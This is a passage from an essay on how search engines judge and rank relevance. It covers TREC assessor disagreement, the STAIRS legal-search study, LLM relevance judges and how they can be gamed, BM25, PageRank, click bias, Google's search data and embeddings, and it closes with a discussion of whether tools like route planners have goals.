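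Other experiments had given similar results. In *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, Cleverdon reported that he had obtained three new sets of judgments for the second Cranfield series, and that the new rankings of 19 indexing methods all correlated with the original at 0.921 or higher. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated this kind of study on a 2019 TREC collection with newer, neural retrieval systems. The ranking of systems was again similar overall, although some systems did much worse under the new judgments.

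Saracevic notes that changing the judge can make a large difference on individual queries, but averaging over many queries hides this. Voorhees found in 2001 that the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding generally relevant pages. Three assessors asked to name the best page or pages for a topic agreed only 34% of the time.

The more serious limitation for step 1 is that these tests only compare systems with each other. NIST warns in its presentation of the method that an absolute score is not meaningful, because it changes with the assessor. The tests are good evidence that retrieval methods have improved, but they don't show that any system finds, say, 75% of what a person needs.

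Voorhees also suggested a "practical upper bound" of 65% precision and 65% recall, because that is how well one person's judgments match another's. Cormack and Grossman (2017) dispute this limit. They report that technology-assisted review, in which a person marks some documents as relevant and software uses the marks to find more, can go well beyond 65% on both measures. The software can match a reviewer better than another person would because it learns from that reviewer's own judgments.

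### One query, several needs

TREC assessors who judge the same topic at least start from the same statement of what someone wants, but people who type the same query into a search engine may want different things.

Jaime Teevan, Susan Dumais and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research asked people to rate search results for their own purposes, then compared the best ordering for each person with the best single ordering for the group. They called the difference the potential for personalization. People often rated the same results for the same query differently, and the potential for personalization increased with the size of the group.

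Consider the householder, the plumber and the tenant who typed "tap still drips after new washer". Suppose there are three pages, and each person finds a different one useful. A list scores 1 for a person if their page comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. Three personal lists would average 1. The best single list averages:

> (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61

The gap is therefore 0.39. If eight householders, one plumber and one tenant typed the query, the best single list would put the householders' page first. Its average score would be about 0.88, and the gap would be 0.12. An engine can score well on average by giving results that suit the majority, even if it repeatedly gives the same few people poor results.

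To close this gap, the engine would need information beyond the query, such as the person's earlier searches, location or clicks. TREC's method cannot measure whether an engine does this well if each topic has only one set of judgments.

### The lawyers who thought they had found enough

Users can also be wrong about how well a search has gone. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's STAIRS system, which found documents containing the words, or combinations of words, that a user specified. They tested it on just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a company in a large lawsuit.

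The two main defence lawyers made 51 requests, and two paralegals turned these into queries. The lawyers graded the results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer was satisfied with it and had said so in writing.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the database that seemed likely to contain more of them, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing which documents came from their own searches. For the 40 requests used in the main results, precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%. The recall figure was a maximum, because the unsampled parts of the database could have contained other relevant documents.

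The main difficulty was guessing which words the documents used. People who criticised an accident called it an "accident", but those personally involved tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Writers also called "trap correction" "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and, in reports of tests in another city, the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing the terms for this one topic and stopped only because they ran out of time.

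Adding words to a query to get fewer results made matters worse. For each word, the searcher had to think of it and the relevant document had to contain it. In Blair and Maron's example, the probabilities for one word are 0.6 and 0.7, and for another they are 0.5 and 0.6. If these are independent, the chance of finding a relevant document with both words is:

> 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five words and a probability of 0.7 throughout, the chance falls to 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%.

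The lawyers were good at recognising relevant documents. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them, their judgments were almost perfectly consistent. But they couldn't list in advance all the words that such documents might contain, which STAIRS required them to do. With STAIRS, the user did much of the work that step 1 attributes to the engine.

Modern engines are better at matching different words for the same thing, so the 20% is not a reliable estimate of their recall. But the lawyers' mistake is still easy to make. They could see that most of the documents they received were useful, but not how many useful ones they had missed. People using web search engines can't see what they missed either, so billions of people being happy with their results is better evidence of precision than of recall.

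### Language models as judges

Hiring assessors is slow and expensive, and search companies have begun using language models in their place. Paul Thomas and colleagues described how Microsoft's Bing did this in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023). They collected feedback from real searchers, then chose a model and instructions that produced judgments agreeing with it. The model could then label far more results than the searchers had, about as accurately as hired assessors.

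Researchers have since built UMBRELA, an open version of Bing's assessor. At TREC in 2024, Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues ranked 75 submissions using UMBRELA's judgments and again using those of human assessors, and found a τ of 0.89 between the two rankings. They concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments for ranking submissions.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected that conclusion. Any sensible judge would rank the poorest submissions low, which raises τ. Among the best 20 submissions, τ was only 0.51, so the human and automatic rankings ordered about 24% of pairs differently. The submission that UMBRELA placed first would have come fifth under the human judgments. Disagreement among the top submissions matters because a researcher with a new method usually wants to know whether it beats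 the best existing ones.

It is hard to say how much of this disagreement is due to the model. Human assessors had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise. They also do not report how well a second group of people would have matched the first on the top 20. Voorhees's 0.938 covers good and bad systems together, so it is not a fair comparison.

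Models and people agree less about individual documents. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) measured agreement with human assessors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored between 0.40 and 0.54 depending on its instructions, and a smaller model, Qwen3-Next, scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Like the lenient and strict assessors in the earlier example, the models differed over how relevant a document had to be before it counted, but they ranked the systems similarly.

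Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o but may not be much better at judging relevance. The 2025 comparison found no clear advantage for larger models or for those that reason at length before answering, and suggested that judging relevance may depend more on calibration than on reasoning. A model can understand a document and still not know how strict a particular assessor is about what counts as relevant. Classifiers trained for a single topic did better. Each learned from one assessor's judgments on that topic, much as Cormack and Grossman's software learns from its reviewer.

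Two papers from 2026 also address the standard a model applies. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines models' tendency to rate documents as more relevant than people do. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that models judge better when given a fuller statement of the need instead of a bare query. This result fits Cuadra and Katter's finding that judgments depend on how the judge thinks the documents will be used.

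### Using the measure as the system

Another objection applies even if the model is very accurate. Clarke and Dietz quote Ian Soboroff of NIST: "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A program that can judge whether documents are relevant can also rank them by its judgments. If the same program is then used to score search systems, its own ranking gets a perfect score, and a system that serves people better can only lose points by disagreeing with it.

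Clarke's team at Waterloo tested the weakness at TREC in 2024. They pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge their relevance, and submitted a ranking based on its judgments. The submission came fifth when scored with UMBRELA's judgments, but 28th when scored with the human assessors' judgments.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them. The agreement between human and automatic evaluation fell:

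| Submissions compared | τ as submitted | τ after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems, τ was −0.40, so the two evaluations ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's judgments, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments.

In earlier studies of disagreement, system rankings stayed much the same when the human assessor changed, because the assessors' differences did not consistently favour particular systems. This offers only limited reassurance about relevance judgments made by a model, whose errors can favour systems built on the same or similar models. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Krisztian Balog and colleagues that found a clear bias of this kind.

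The same simulation also provides good evidence for step 1. Reordering the results with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' scores under *human* judgments, even though UMBRELA was poor at evaluating systems that used it.

### Judging for someone else's need

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), by Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues, asks whether a model's judgment really differs from a person's if nobody can tell them apart. Clarke and Dietz think it does, because only people carry out the tasks that make information useful. The answer depends on whether the question is about predicting relevance judgments or having the authority to make them.

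People can predict which documents will meet a need without having that need themselves. A hired assessor doesn't have to be fixing a tap to recognise a page that would help. Dreyfus could reply that the assessor has had other needs and draws on that experience to understand the householder's problem. A language model is a stronger counterexample because it has no obvious concerns of its own. To the extent that it predicts people's judgments as well as other people do, having concerns isn't necessary for sorting documents as people would. Current results support this fairly well for whole rankings, but less well for individual documents and the best systems.

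A model that predicts people's relevance judgments accurately still has no authority over what is relevant, just as someone who predicts every verdict of a court doesn't decide any cases. If householders began to prefer videos to written instructions, a model that kept recommending written instructions would become less accurate, but the householders would not be making a mistake. Thomas and colleagues' method reflects this, since they chose their model by its agreement with searchers. Clarke and Dietz are right that the standard has to come from people, but that doesn't show that a model must be bad at applying it.

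Using people's judgments as the standard also limits what a test can detect. A model could score well by predicting mistaken preferences, such as the earlier patient's preference for the dosing guide. Researchers would have to follow such patients after the search and measure their blood pressure to find out whether the model served their needs.

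## How search engines come to rank what people find relevant

Someone with a dripping tap types a few words, and a ranking program has to put a page about worn valve seats above thousands of others. The information it uses to do this comes from people, often ones who were not searching for anything. Early methods relied on the words authors chose. Web engines added the links between pages and then their own users' clicks. Newer methods train neural networks on records of what people wrote, clicked and judged.

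### Weighting words

A crude way to score a page is to count how many words it shares with the query, but then "after" counts as much as "washer". *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972) proposed giving more weight to words that occur in fewer documents.

The proposal did not use the meanings of words. "Cocoa" is more specific than "beverage", but a search depends on how many documents contain each word, which a dictionary doesn't record. In a test collection about information science, the most common word stem was "index-", which occurred in 199 of 797 documents. The word has a fairly precise meaning, yet matching it did little to distinguish one document from another.

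Dropping the common words made things worse, because people's requests are full of them. In the same collection, the highest recall that a search could reach fell from 75% to 25%. Spärck Jones therefore kept every word but varied its weight. If a collection has N documents and a word occurs in n of them:

> weight = f(N) − f(n) + 1, where f(n) is log₂ n rounded up

Search engines can rank documents by giving rarer words more weight. In a collection of 200 documents, a word that occurs in 90 of them has a weight of 2, and a word that occurs in 3 has a weight of 7. A document that matches a request on two words, found in 15 and 43 documents, scores 5 + 3 = 8. A document that matches on two words found in 3 and 7 documents scores 7 + 6 = 13. A simple count of matching words would have tied them. On three test collections, this weighting improved results about as much as carefully constructed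 thesauri had.

The method became known as inverse document frequency, or IDF, and many people regarded it as a rule of thumb. In 2004 Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, reviewed attempts to explain it and found a good justification in probability theory. Let p be the chance that a relevant document contains the word, and q the chance that an irrelevant one does. The word's weight is then:

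> w = log [ p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) ]

Before anyone has judged a document, there is no evidence about p, so the designer sets it to one half and p drops out of the formula. Nearly every document in a large collection is irrelevant to any given query, so q is close to n/N. The formula then reduces to log [ (N − n) / n ], which is roughly the modern form of IDF.

The derivation also shows where a person's judgments would enter. Suppose the user has marked R documents as relevant, and r of these contain the word. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, give the weight as:

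> w = log [ (r + 0.5)(N − n − R + r + 0.5) / (n − r + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5) ]

The added halves prevent infinite weights when a count is zero. If 100 of 10,000 pages contain "washer", the word's weight is 4.6 before any pages are judged, using natural logarithms. With the same pages, the weight rises to 5.9 if the householder marks ten as relevant and eight of those contain "washer", and falls to 2.8 if only one of the ten does.

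These judgments can also supply words the householder didn't know. If most of the marked pages contain "seat", the program can add that word to the query and find pages that never mention a washer. Without real judgments, some systems assume the first five or ten results are relevant and take new words from them. According to Robertson and Zaragoza, this improves results on average but tends to fail on difficult queries, where the first results may be poor.

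IDF treats a page that mentions washers once like one that mentions them 20 times. BM25, a scoring formula that researchers still use as a standard of comparison, takes the number of mentions into account. It adds up the following quantity for every word in the query:

> w × tf / ( k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length) + tf )

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs on the page, w is the word's weight, and k₁ and b are settings. On a page of average length with k₁ = 1, a word that occurs once adds half of its weight to the page's score, a word that occurs twice adds two thirds, and a word that occurs ten times adds ten elevenths. A word can never add more than its full weight, however often it is repeated.

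The ceiling follows from assuming that a page either is or isn't about the concept a word stands for, and that authors use the word more often when it is. Repetition is therefore evidence that the page is about the concept. At best it can make that certain, but it can't show that the householder would find the page useful.

The formula also adjusts for page length. A long page may repeat a word because its author is wordy, and then the count should shrink in proportion to the length. If the page repeats the word because it covers more material, the count should stay as it is. The setting b is a compromise between the two. With b = 0.5 and k₁ = 1, a single mention on a page ten times the average length scores only 15% of the word's weight.

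A page with none of the query's words scores zero, so the program can skip it. But this also means the program misses relevant documents that use different words, as happened to the lawyers in Blair and Maron's test. A report that calls an accident only an "unfortunate situation" scores zero for "accident".

BM25 gets its information about what matters from two groups of people. The user picks the search words, and thousands of authors, who had no idea anyone would search for those words, determine through their writing how informative each one is. Engineers tune k₁ and b on collections that people have judged for relevance, but otherwise the formula uses no reader's opinion of any page.

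### Deciding what to show

A score puts pages in order but doesn't determine how many are worth showing. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, examined the assumption behind most ranking, that a system serves its user best by listing documents in order of their probability of relevance. Van Rijsbergen, in *Probabilistic Retrieval*, states the principle with the qualification that the result is the best obtainable from the data the system has, so a system with poor data can follow the principle perfectly and still return poor results.

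The principle becomes clearer when mistakes have costs. Suppose showing a useless document costs a, missing a useful one costs b, and a certain document has probability p of being relevant. The expected cost of showing it is a(1 − p), and the expected cost of leaving it out is bp. Showing it is better when:

> a(1 − p) < bp, or equivalently p > a / (a + b)

A casual reader might mind reading a useless document as much as missing a useful one, so a = b = 1 and the threshold is 50%. For a lawyer who could lose a case over one missing letter, a might be 1 and b might be 99, which gives a threshold of 1%. A document with a 5% chance of being relevant therefore belongs in the lawyer's results but not in the casual reader's. If there are 1,000 such documents, the lawyer can expect to read 950 useless ones, for a total penalty of 950. Skipping them all would mean missing about 50 useful ones, for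 a penalty of 4,950.

The two thresholds differ because the users differ in how much each kind of mistake matters to them. A system could not work this out from the collection, however well it estimated p.

A ranked list lets a search engine work without most of this information, because users can decide how far to read based on what is at stake for them. *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), a section of a textbook, gives a rule for choosing the next document by comparing expected costs. If those costs are the same for every document, the rule always selects the document with the highest probability of relevance, whatever the costs are. The lawyer and the reader should therefore get the same ranked list, but the lawyer should read much further down it.

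Searchers usually have to decide what to read without knowing how likely each result is to be relevant. Robertson and Zaragoza turn the probability of relevance into a simple sum of word weights by dropping every quantity that doesn't affect the order of the results. The resulting scores can't easily be turned back into probabilities, so a lawyer looking at the 200th result can't tell whether its chance of being relevant is 5% or 0.5%.

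William Cooper, who devised the definition of logical relevance, also showed a flaw in the principle with a counterexample. Suppose 100 people type the same query. Any one of documents D1 to D9 would satisfy 60 of them, and the other 40 want only D10. Each of D1 to D9 is relevant to 60% of users and D10 to 40%, so ranking by probability puts D10 last, and the 40 people who want it have to get through nine documents that are useless to them.

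Li (2010), in *Ranking in Information Retrieval*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same puzzle with different numbers and a better order, which puts D10 second. The two orders compare as follows:

| | D1 to D9, then D10 | D1, D10, then D2 to D9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of relevant documents in the first nine | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Users who find something useful in the first nine | 60% | 100% |
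| Average number of useless documents before the first useful one | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Ranking by probability does best on the first measure, which counts relevant documents. It does much worse on the other two because it scores each document separately, which Robertson identified as the main difficulty. D10 is a better choice for second place than D2, even though D2 looks good on its own, because anyone whom D1 has not satisfied must want D10.

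Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, turned this reasoning into a method. Their program chooses the first result as usual, then chooses each later one as if all the results above it were irrelevant. Someone who searches for "Trojan horse", for example, may want pages about malware or about the siege of Troy. If the first result is about malware and is assumed to be irrelevant, other pages about malware become less likely to help and pages about Troy more likely. Finding the best possible list is computationally intractable, but on TREC queries this shortcut found at least one relevant document more often than ordinary ranking did.

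Robertson and Zaragoza reply that such counterexamples involve a population of users, and that the principle holds for one individual. This is correct if the system can identify what the individual wants. An engine that has only the query must treat the user as a random person who types it, so Cooper's problem still applies.

Chen and Karger's method also requires knowing whether the person wants a single good page or as many as possible. They argue that designers should pick the measure that reflects what users want and then build the ranking to maximise it. They concede that this "teaches to the test", but reply that this does no harm when the test measures the right thing. The designer has to decide whether it does, and one who counted relevant documents for people who needed only one would build the worse list in the table.

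### Links as recommendations

By the late 1990s, matching words was no longer enough to rank web pages by relevance. Kleinberg's example was the query "Harvard", a word that appeared on more than a million pages. The university's home page did not use the word most often or most prominently, so no formula based only on a page's own text would have put it first. Some pages didn't even contain the words that described them. For example, the home pages of the leading search engines of the time mostly left out the phrase "search engine".

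Other people can describe a page when they link to it. A link usually has a few clickable words, called anchor text, and Robertson considers these an extremely good source of words for indexing the linked page. If hundreds of people link to a site with the words "search engine", an engine can return the site for that phrase.

Links also carry information about quality, because somebody thought each one worth making. A simple count favours shops such as Amazon, which collect a huge number of links whatever the topic. *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (Kleinberg, 1999) therefore gives each page two scores, one as an authority (a good source on the topic) and one as a hub (a page that links to good sources, such as a hobbyist's list of favourite sites). Hubs are useful because rivals seldom link to each other, but an outsider may link to all of them.

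*Global Abductive Inference and Authoritative Sources* (Clark, 2002) describes a search method based on links and treats it as a possible answer to Fodor's version of the relevance problem. An ordinary text search first produces a set of pages. The program then adds pages that these link to and pages that link to them, since the best sources may not contain the words of the query. After that, it uses only the links between pages, not their text.

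It starts by giving every hub a score of 1, then repeats two steps, which *HITS*, a set of lecture slides on the method, expresses as sums:

1. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it.
2. A page's hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to.

Suppose there are three hubs. The first, h1, links to a1 and a2. The second, h2, links to a1, a2 and a3. The third, h3, links only to a3. Each of the three "a" pages has two incoming links, so counting links can't separate them. The two steps give:

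| | a1 | a2 | a3 | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Round 3 | 48 | 48 | 36 | 96 | 132 | 36 |

In practice, the program rescales the scores after each round to stop them from growing. The ratio of a3's score to a1's falls from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.75, and settles at about 0.73. It falls because a3's score depends partly on h3, which links only to a3 and so has a low score itself.

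PageRank, which Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin introduced in 1998, interprets links differently. It imagines someone who wanders the web by clicking links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this surfer spends on it. If page q has L(q) outgoing links, N is the number of pages, and d is the chance of following a link rather than jumping (often 0.85), then:

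> PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over all pages q that link to p

PageRank gives each page on the web a single score, which an engine can calculate before it receives any query, while Kleinberg's method works on a set of pages collected for a particular query.

PageRank and Kleinberg's method can also rank pages differently when given the same links. None of the three hubs has an incoming link, so PageRank gives them equal scores, and each hub divides its score equally among the pages it links to. If each hub's score is 1, a1 and a2 receive 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 each, while a3 receives 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 because h3 links only to a3. PageRank therefore ranks a3 first, although Kleinberg's method ranks it last.

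Someone who recommends a single page may be very selective or may not know the subject well, and the links don't show which. Engineers have to test each interpretation by comparing the rankings it produces with people's judgments. The order of the results therefore depends as much on a theory of what people's links mean as on the links themselves.

The information also becomes less reliable once authors know that engines use it. Suppose the owner of a useless page x creates two new hubs, each linking to a1, a2 and x. In round 2 of Kleinberg's method, x then scores 20 and a3 scores only 12, although only the owner has recommended x. The new hubs look expert because they copy other people's good recommendations.

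### Clicks and the pull of first place

Clicks come from people who need the information at the time, whereas someone who links to a page about worn valve seats may never have had a dripping tap. A search engine can also collect clicks without asking users anything. But a click shows only that a title and short extract looked promising, and some results get more clicks partly because people are much more likely to see them.

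In a 2005 study, Thorsten Joachims, Bing Pan and colleagues at Cornell University tracked students' eyes as they used Google. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked on the first far more. To test whether this was because the first result was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some of the students. These students still clicked mostly on the first result, even when it was less relevant than the second.

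For their 2007 paper *In Google We Trust*, Pan and colleagues showed students the first page of Google results in reverse order. The students looked further down the list than usual, so they were paying some attention to content, but they still often chose results near the top that were less relevant than others lower down. They were relying partly on Google's ranking, so their clicks partly reflected that ranking.

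A search engine that just promoted the most-clicked pages would reinforce its own mistakes. A poor page in first place would attract clicks because of its position, and those clicks would keep it there.

Joachims's team suggested treating clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks on the third, they probably preferred it to the two above. Position can't explain this choice, since it favoured the skipped results. Preferences inferred this way agreed with those of human judges about four times out of five.

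A later correction divides each result's clicks by the chance that people looked at it. Suppose 100 people see a list on which 90% look at the first result and 30% look at the fifth. The first gets 27 clicks and the fifth gets 15:

- first result: 27 / 0.9 = 30
- fifth result: 15 / 0.3 = 50

If everyone had looked at both results, the fifth would probably have gotten more clicks. Engineers can estimate how likely users are to look at each position by randomly moving some results up or down for a small share of users, so that the same page appears in several positions.

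The calculation assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result. But in the Cornell studies, students looked at the second result about as often as the first and still preferred the first. Correcting for this trust in the higher-ranked result requires a second adjustment. Neither adjustment helps with a page the engine never shows, because nobody can click on it.

### What the Google case revealed

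Search companies say little about how they use clicks, but an antitrust case against Google made some details public. In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court's September 2025 opinion on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, describes the company's data at length.

One of Google's core ranking systems, Navboost, combines records of what people searched for and which web results they clicked on. A witness called it a "memorization system" and compared it to a giant table. A larger log called Glue includes Navboost's data and covers features such as maps and images, along with the user's location and type of device. Google records how long people hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they come back from a page. A quick return makes a click weaker evidence of relevance,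 since it suggests that the page was not what the person had hoped for.

Navboost uses 13 months of this data. The court found that Microsoft's Bing would need over 17 years to collect the same amount. Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Google's queries were also much more varied. An expert analysed 3.7 million distinct phrases searched for on Google or Bing during one week and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

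Variety matters because so many queries are unusual. A Google document from the case estimated that rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of distinct ones. An engine can learn a great deal about "facebook" from past clicks, but it has none for a phrase that no one has typed before.

Some queries change meaning over time. A Google document gives the example of "us open", which probably refers to golf in June and tennis in September. The query and the text of most of the pages stay the same, but people's behaviour changes, and search engines can detect this from clicks within hours.

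One internal Google document described the exchange with users this way: "With every query, we give a little knowledge, and get a little back." Google used the data to rank pages and to help decide which pages to crawl, how often to revisit them and what to include in the index. What earlier users wanted therefore affects which pages a later user can find at all.

These documents are good evidence because Google's staff wrote them for their colleagues. Rivals testified that the data would help them, though they had an obvious interest in getting it. Experts on both sides also treated it as valuable. Google's own expert said that a competitor could use the data to train a language model that imitated Google's ranking, but made clear that this didn't mean matching Google's quality. The court ordered Google to share some of the data with qualified competitors but let it keep the models it had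 built from the data.

The comparison with 17 years of Bing's data is about quantity, and Google's ranking was not necessarily better in the same proportion. The opinion describes a newer Google model that gave better results than earlier ones while using a hundredth of the data.

### Learned embeddings

That model, RankEmbed, converts texts into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, that a neural network produces from a text. To compare a query with a page, the system multiplies the corresponding numbers in their embeddings and adds up the results. A higher total means a closer match.

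A toy version with two numbers shows the idea. Suppose the query "tap still drips after new washer" becomes (0.9, 0.4), a page about worn valve seats becomes (0.8, 0.6), and a page about washing machines becomes (0.2, 0.9):

- worn valve seats: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96
- washing machines: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54

The page about valve seats ranks first even if it contains none of the query's words. "Accident" and "unfortunate situation" can likewise end up close together, which would have helped the lawyers in the STAIRS test.

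The network learns the numbers from examples. Engineers give it many queries, each with a page that counts as relevant and several that don't. Whenever an irrelevant page scores too high, training adjusts the network slightly to raise the relevant page's score and lower the other's. After millions of examples, the network can usually place new queries near suitable pages too. What it learns depends on who decided which pages counted as relevant.

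According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google trained RankEmbed on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores from hired human raters. Google's vice president of search testified that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, was particularly helpful with rare queries, where understanding the language matters more. An embedding model can apply what it learned from one person's click on a page about valve seats to another person's differently worded question about a drip, whereas Navboost can reuse a click only when the same query comes up again.

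This kind of generalisation has limits, which researchers test by using a model on subjects its training examples did not cover. Nandan Thakur and colleagues did this in *BEIR* (2021), using 18 retrieval tests on subjects such as medicine, finance and scientific claims. Many of the models had learned from real Bing queries and passages that people had marked as answering them. On unfamiliar subjects, several embedding models did worse than BM25, which needs no training examples.

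Embedding models have improved greatly since then, and newer tests are harder. In *BRIGHT*, which Hongjin Su and colleagues presented in 2025, a question may share neither words nor an apparent subject with the documents that help answer it. The right document for a mathematics problem, for example, might be another problem that uses the same theorem. Scores run from 0 to 100, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. A model that scored 59 on a standard set of retrieval tests scored only 18 on *BRIGHT*.

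Patrick Wilson's student of concept formation needed writings about chimpanzees. A search engine can't easily learn to meet such a need from clicks, because people seldom click on a document when they can't see its connection to their question.

In *ReasonIR* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues made up for the shortage of examples by having a language model write them. For each document, the language model wrote a difficult question that the document would help answer, and a second document that looked related but didn't help. An embedding model trained on these examples and on existing public data scored about 30 on *BRIGHT*, and about 37 when another model reordered its results. Later systems have scored higher.

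The language model wrote the questions, and no searcher had asked them or clicked on anything in response. The model could write them because it had learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of which explains what is relevant to what. The test still relied on people, because many of the documents counted as relevant were ones that people had cited when answering real questions online.

Orion Weller and colleagues showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that the length of an embedding limits which sets of documents a search engine can put at the top, however many examples it learns from. Suppose each text has only one number, and three documents have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If each document's score is its number multiplied by the query's, a positive query number puts the third document first and a negative one puts the first document first. No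 query can put the second document first, even when it is the most relevant. Longer embeddings allow many more combinations, but for any fixed length, a large enough collection has some combinations of documents that no query can put at the top.

Weller's team built a test around this limit, using simple statements about what people like and questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" The best single-embedding models found fewer than 20% of the relevant documents in their first 100 results from a collection of 50,000. BM25 did far better, because the documents that answered the question contained the rare word "quokkas".

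## In what sense a search engine has no goals

Engineers tune BM25 until its rankings agree better with people's judgments, and they train embedding models to give relevant pages higher scores. If raising a number counts as having a goal, then search engines have several goals and step 2 of the argument is false. People who say a search engine has no goals usually mean something else by "goal", but the word has too many uses for their claim to be clear.

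### Four things called a goal

At least four different things go by the name:

1. a designer's purpose, which is what the people who built a system wanted it for
2. an optimised function, which is the quantity that engineers or a training process increased while building it
3. a supplied target, which is what a user asks for on one occasion
4. a pursued outcome, which is a state of the world that the system itself selects actions to bring about

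*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes the first version of Google, whose purpose is easy to distinguish from the function it optimised. The purpose was to provide high-quality results, but the ranking function contained no instruction to do so. It counted matching words, weighted them by whether they appeared in a title, in large type or in anchor text, and combined the total with PageRank. Brin and Page called choosing the weights "something of a black art". Trusted users could rate their search results, and the system saved the ratings. When Brin and Page changed the ranking function, they could see how the change affected every search already rated, so people did the optimising and the program only calculated the scores.

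Here is how five familiar systems compare:

| System | Designer's purpose | Optimised function | Supplied target | Pursued outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | a comfortable room | none | the temperature on the dial | a room at that temperature, in a minimal sense |
| Library catalogue | readers finding books | none | an author, title or subject | none |
| Ranking function | useful results | agreement with clicks or judgments | the query | none, or at most a click |
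| Route planner | drivers arriving sooner | accuracy of predicted travel times | the destination | none |
| Recommendation feed | people coming back | predicted engagement | none | attention, to a varying degree |

Describing a thermostat as "selecting actions to bring about an outcome" is a stretch, but not absurd. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so it can make up for heat lost through an open window without any information about the window. But it has only two actions and a fixed rule for switching between them, and it doesn't compare their outcomes.

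A ranking function lacks even the feedback a thermostat has. After the householder opens the third result, the function doesn't check whether the tap has stopped dripping or try another page if it hasn't.

A route planner compares the effects of actions by predicting how long each route would take, but the driver, not the planner, takes those actions.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the example of a route planner to defend the idea of powerful software without goals. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was part of his criticism of a research institute that worried about the goals of future AI systems.

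Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the program isn't trying to maximise any quantity in the world, and therefore has no reason to trick the driver. He granted that someone could describe its behaviour with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. But any behaviour can be described this way, so the description is not evidence of a goal.

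He expressed the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. His examples of tools included Google Search and Watson, IBM's quiz program, which could display its best answers with their scores and let someone else speak. He wrote that describing a tool as "wanting" something is a category error.

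Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an earlier exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, contains a sketch of such a program. In words, it does the following:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from the data.
3. Score each outcome, and remember the action with the highest score so far.
4. Report that action.

Suppose someone asks for the fastest way to the station, and the program predicts 31, 24 and 28 minutes for three routes. It stores the 31-minute route, replaces it with the 24-minute one, rejects the 28-minute one and reports the 24-minute route. If the person then asks to avoid the toll bridge, and the 24-minute route crosses it, the same program reports the 28-minute route. The person supplies the target each time, and it has no influence once the program has answered.

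One of Tallinn's two objections was that a tool may have implicit goals. A system that answers questions might be maximising the probability that its answers are true, and nearly every AI system has parts that explicitly maximise something. This is correct, but these are functions optimised as steps in a calculation. A program that finds the largest number in a list also maximises something, and it would be odd to say it wants the number to be large.

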